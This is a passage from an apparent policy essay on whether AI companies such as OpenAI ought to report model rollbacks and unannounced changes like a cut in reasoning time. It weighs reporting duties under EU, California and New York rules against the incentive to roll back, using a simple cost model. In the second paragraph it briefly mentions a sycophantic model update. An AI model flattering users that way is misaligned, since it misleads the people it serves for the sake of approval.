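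OpenAI reported all of this in a single release-notes entry dated 4 February, 25 days after the first change. It had posted other entries in between, including one on 22 January about the model's personality, and could easily have mentioned the deliberate cut then. It could not have announced the accidental cut before noticing it, but announcing the deliberate one on 10 January might have helped it notice sooner, because customers using Extended would have known to check whether their answers had changed too.

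This affected quality, and nobody has linked it to any harm, but the same kind of setting can also affect safety. While OpenAI was routing people in distress to a reasoning model, an unannounced cut in thinking time could have weakened that protection without any change to the model or its filters. OpenAI made the cut because of what users preferred, which it had also relied on when it launched the sycophantic update.

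On this record, OpenAI has kept its promise for many changes it expected users to notice or welcome, but not for the January cut. It says it periodically adjusts thinking time as part of its experiments. Announcing every experiment in advance could spoil the results, because people may rate a model lower if they know it is thinking less. OpenAI could avoid most of that problem by publishing a dated entry once the change reaches everyone.

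### Whether a duty to report discourages rollbacks

The main objection to making companies report rollbacks is that they would roll back less often. A report takes staff time, may attract journalists and lawyers, and lets customers know that something was wrong. If a fault is borderline, a company might prefer to leave the update in place and fix the fault quietly in the next release.

The example in the first section shows how strong this effect could be. There, a rollback gains 20 units a day and causes 60 units of disruption, so it is worthwhile if a fix is more than three days away. If reporting the rollback burdens the company by another 40 units, the company gains from a rollback only if the fix is more than five days away, so users keep the faulty version when a fix is between three and five days away.

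However, the effect depends on what triggers the duty to report. If the company has to report the fault whether or not it rolls back, it loses the 40 units either way and the threshold returns to three days. If regulators are harsher with a company that knowingly left a fault in place, so that it then loses 90 units by reporting, a rollback becomes worthwhile whenever the fix is more than half a day away. Companies therefore have more reason to roll back if the duty starts when they find a safety fault than if it starts when they roll back.

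A company can avoid a duty to report the faults it finds by not looking for them. In early 2025 OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it would have had little to report. The EU code partly addresses this problem by requiring companies to check press reports, social media and incident databases as well as their own data.

Legislators have also tried to make reporting less risky for companies. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, much as reporting a data breach under EU privacy law doesn't automatically bring a penalty, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. In California, reports stay out of public records, but the attorney general, who sues companies for violations, may share them with other agencies. New York's office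 must consider sending its reports to the state's attorney general, and cautious company lawyers may see a risk in both states' provisions.

Supporters of reporting reply that it would make rollbacks routine. A single notice looks like an admission of failure, but if every large company filed several a year, people would learn little about a company from one more. Companies could also stop debating whether each rollback is embarrassing enough to hide. This is plausible, and release notes already work somewhat like this for ordinary changes, but it hasn't happened yet for safety faults. It would also require a rule that applies to every company, because under a voluntary system the first to report looks worse than its rivals.

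Routine reports would have to be short, or regulators would be unable to keep up with them and companies would resist filing them. In most cases, the date, the versions involved, the trigger, the suspected harm and the number of users affected would be enough. A regulator could ask for more when a case looked serious, provided the company had kept the evidence. According to act legal, the Commission wants companies to record relevant information before an incident occurs, because it is easily overwritten or lost before they learn of the incident. A rollback adds to that risk because it takes the faulty version out of service. The company would need to keep the withdrawn snapshot, the prompt and the test results so that others could later check its explanation.
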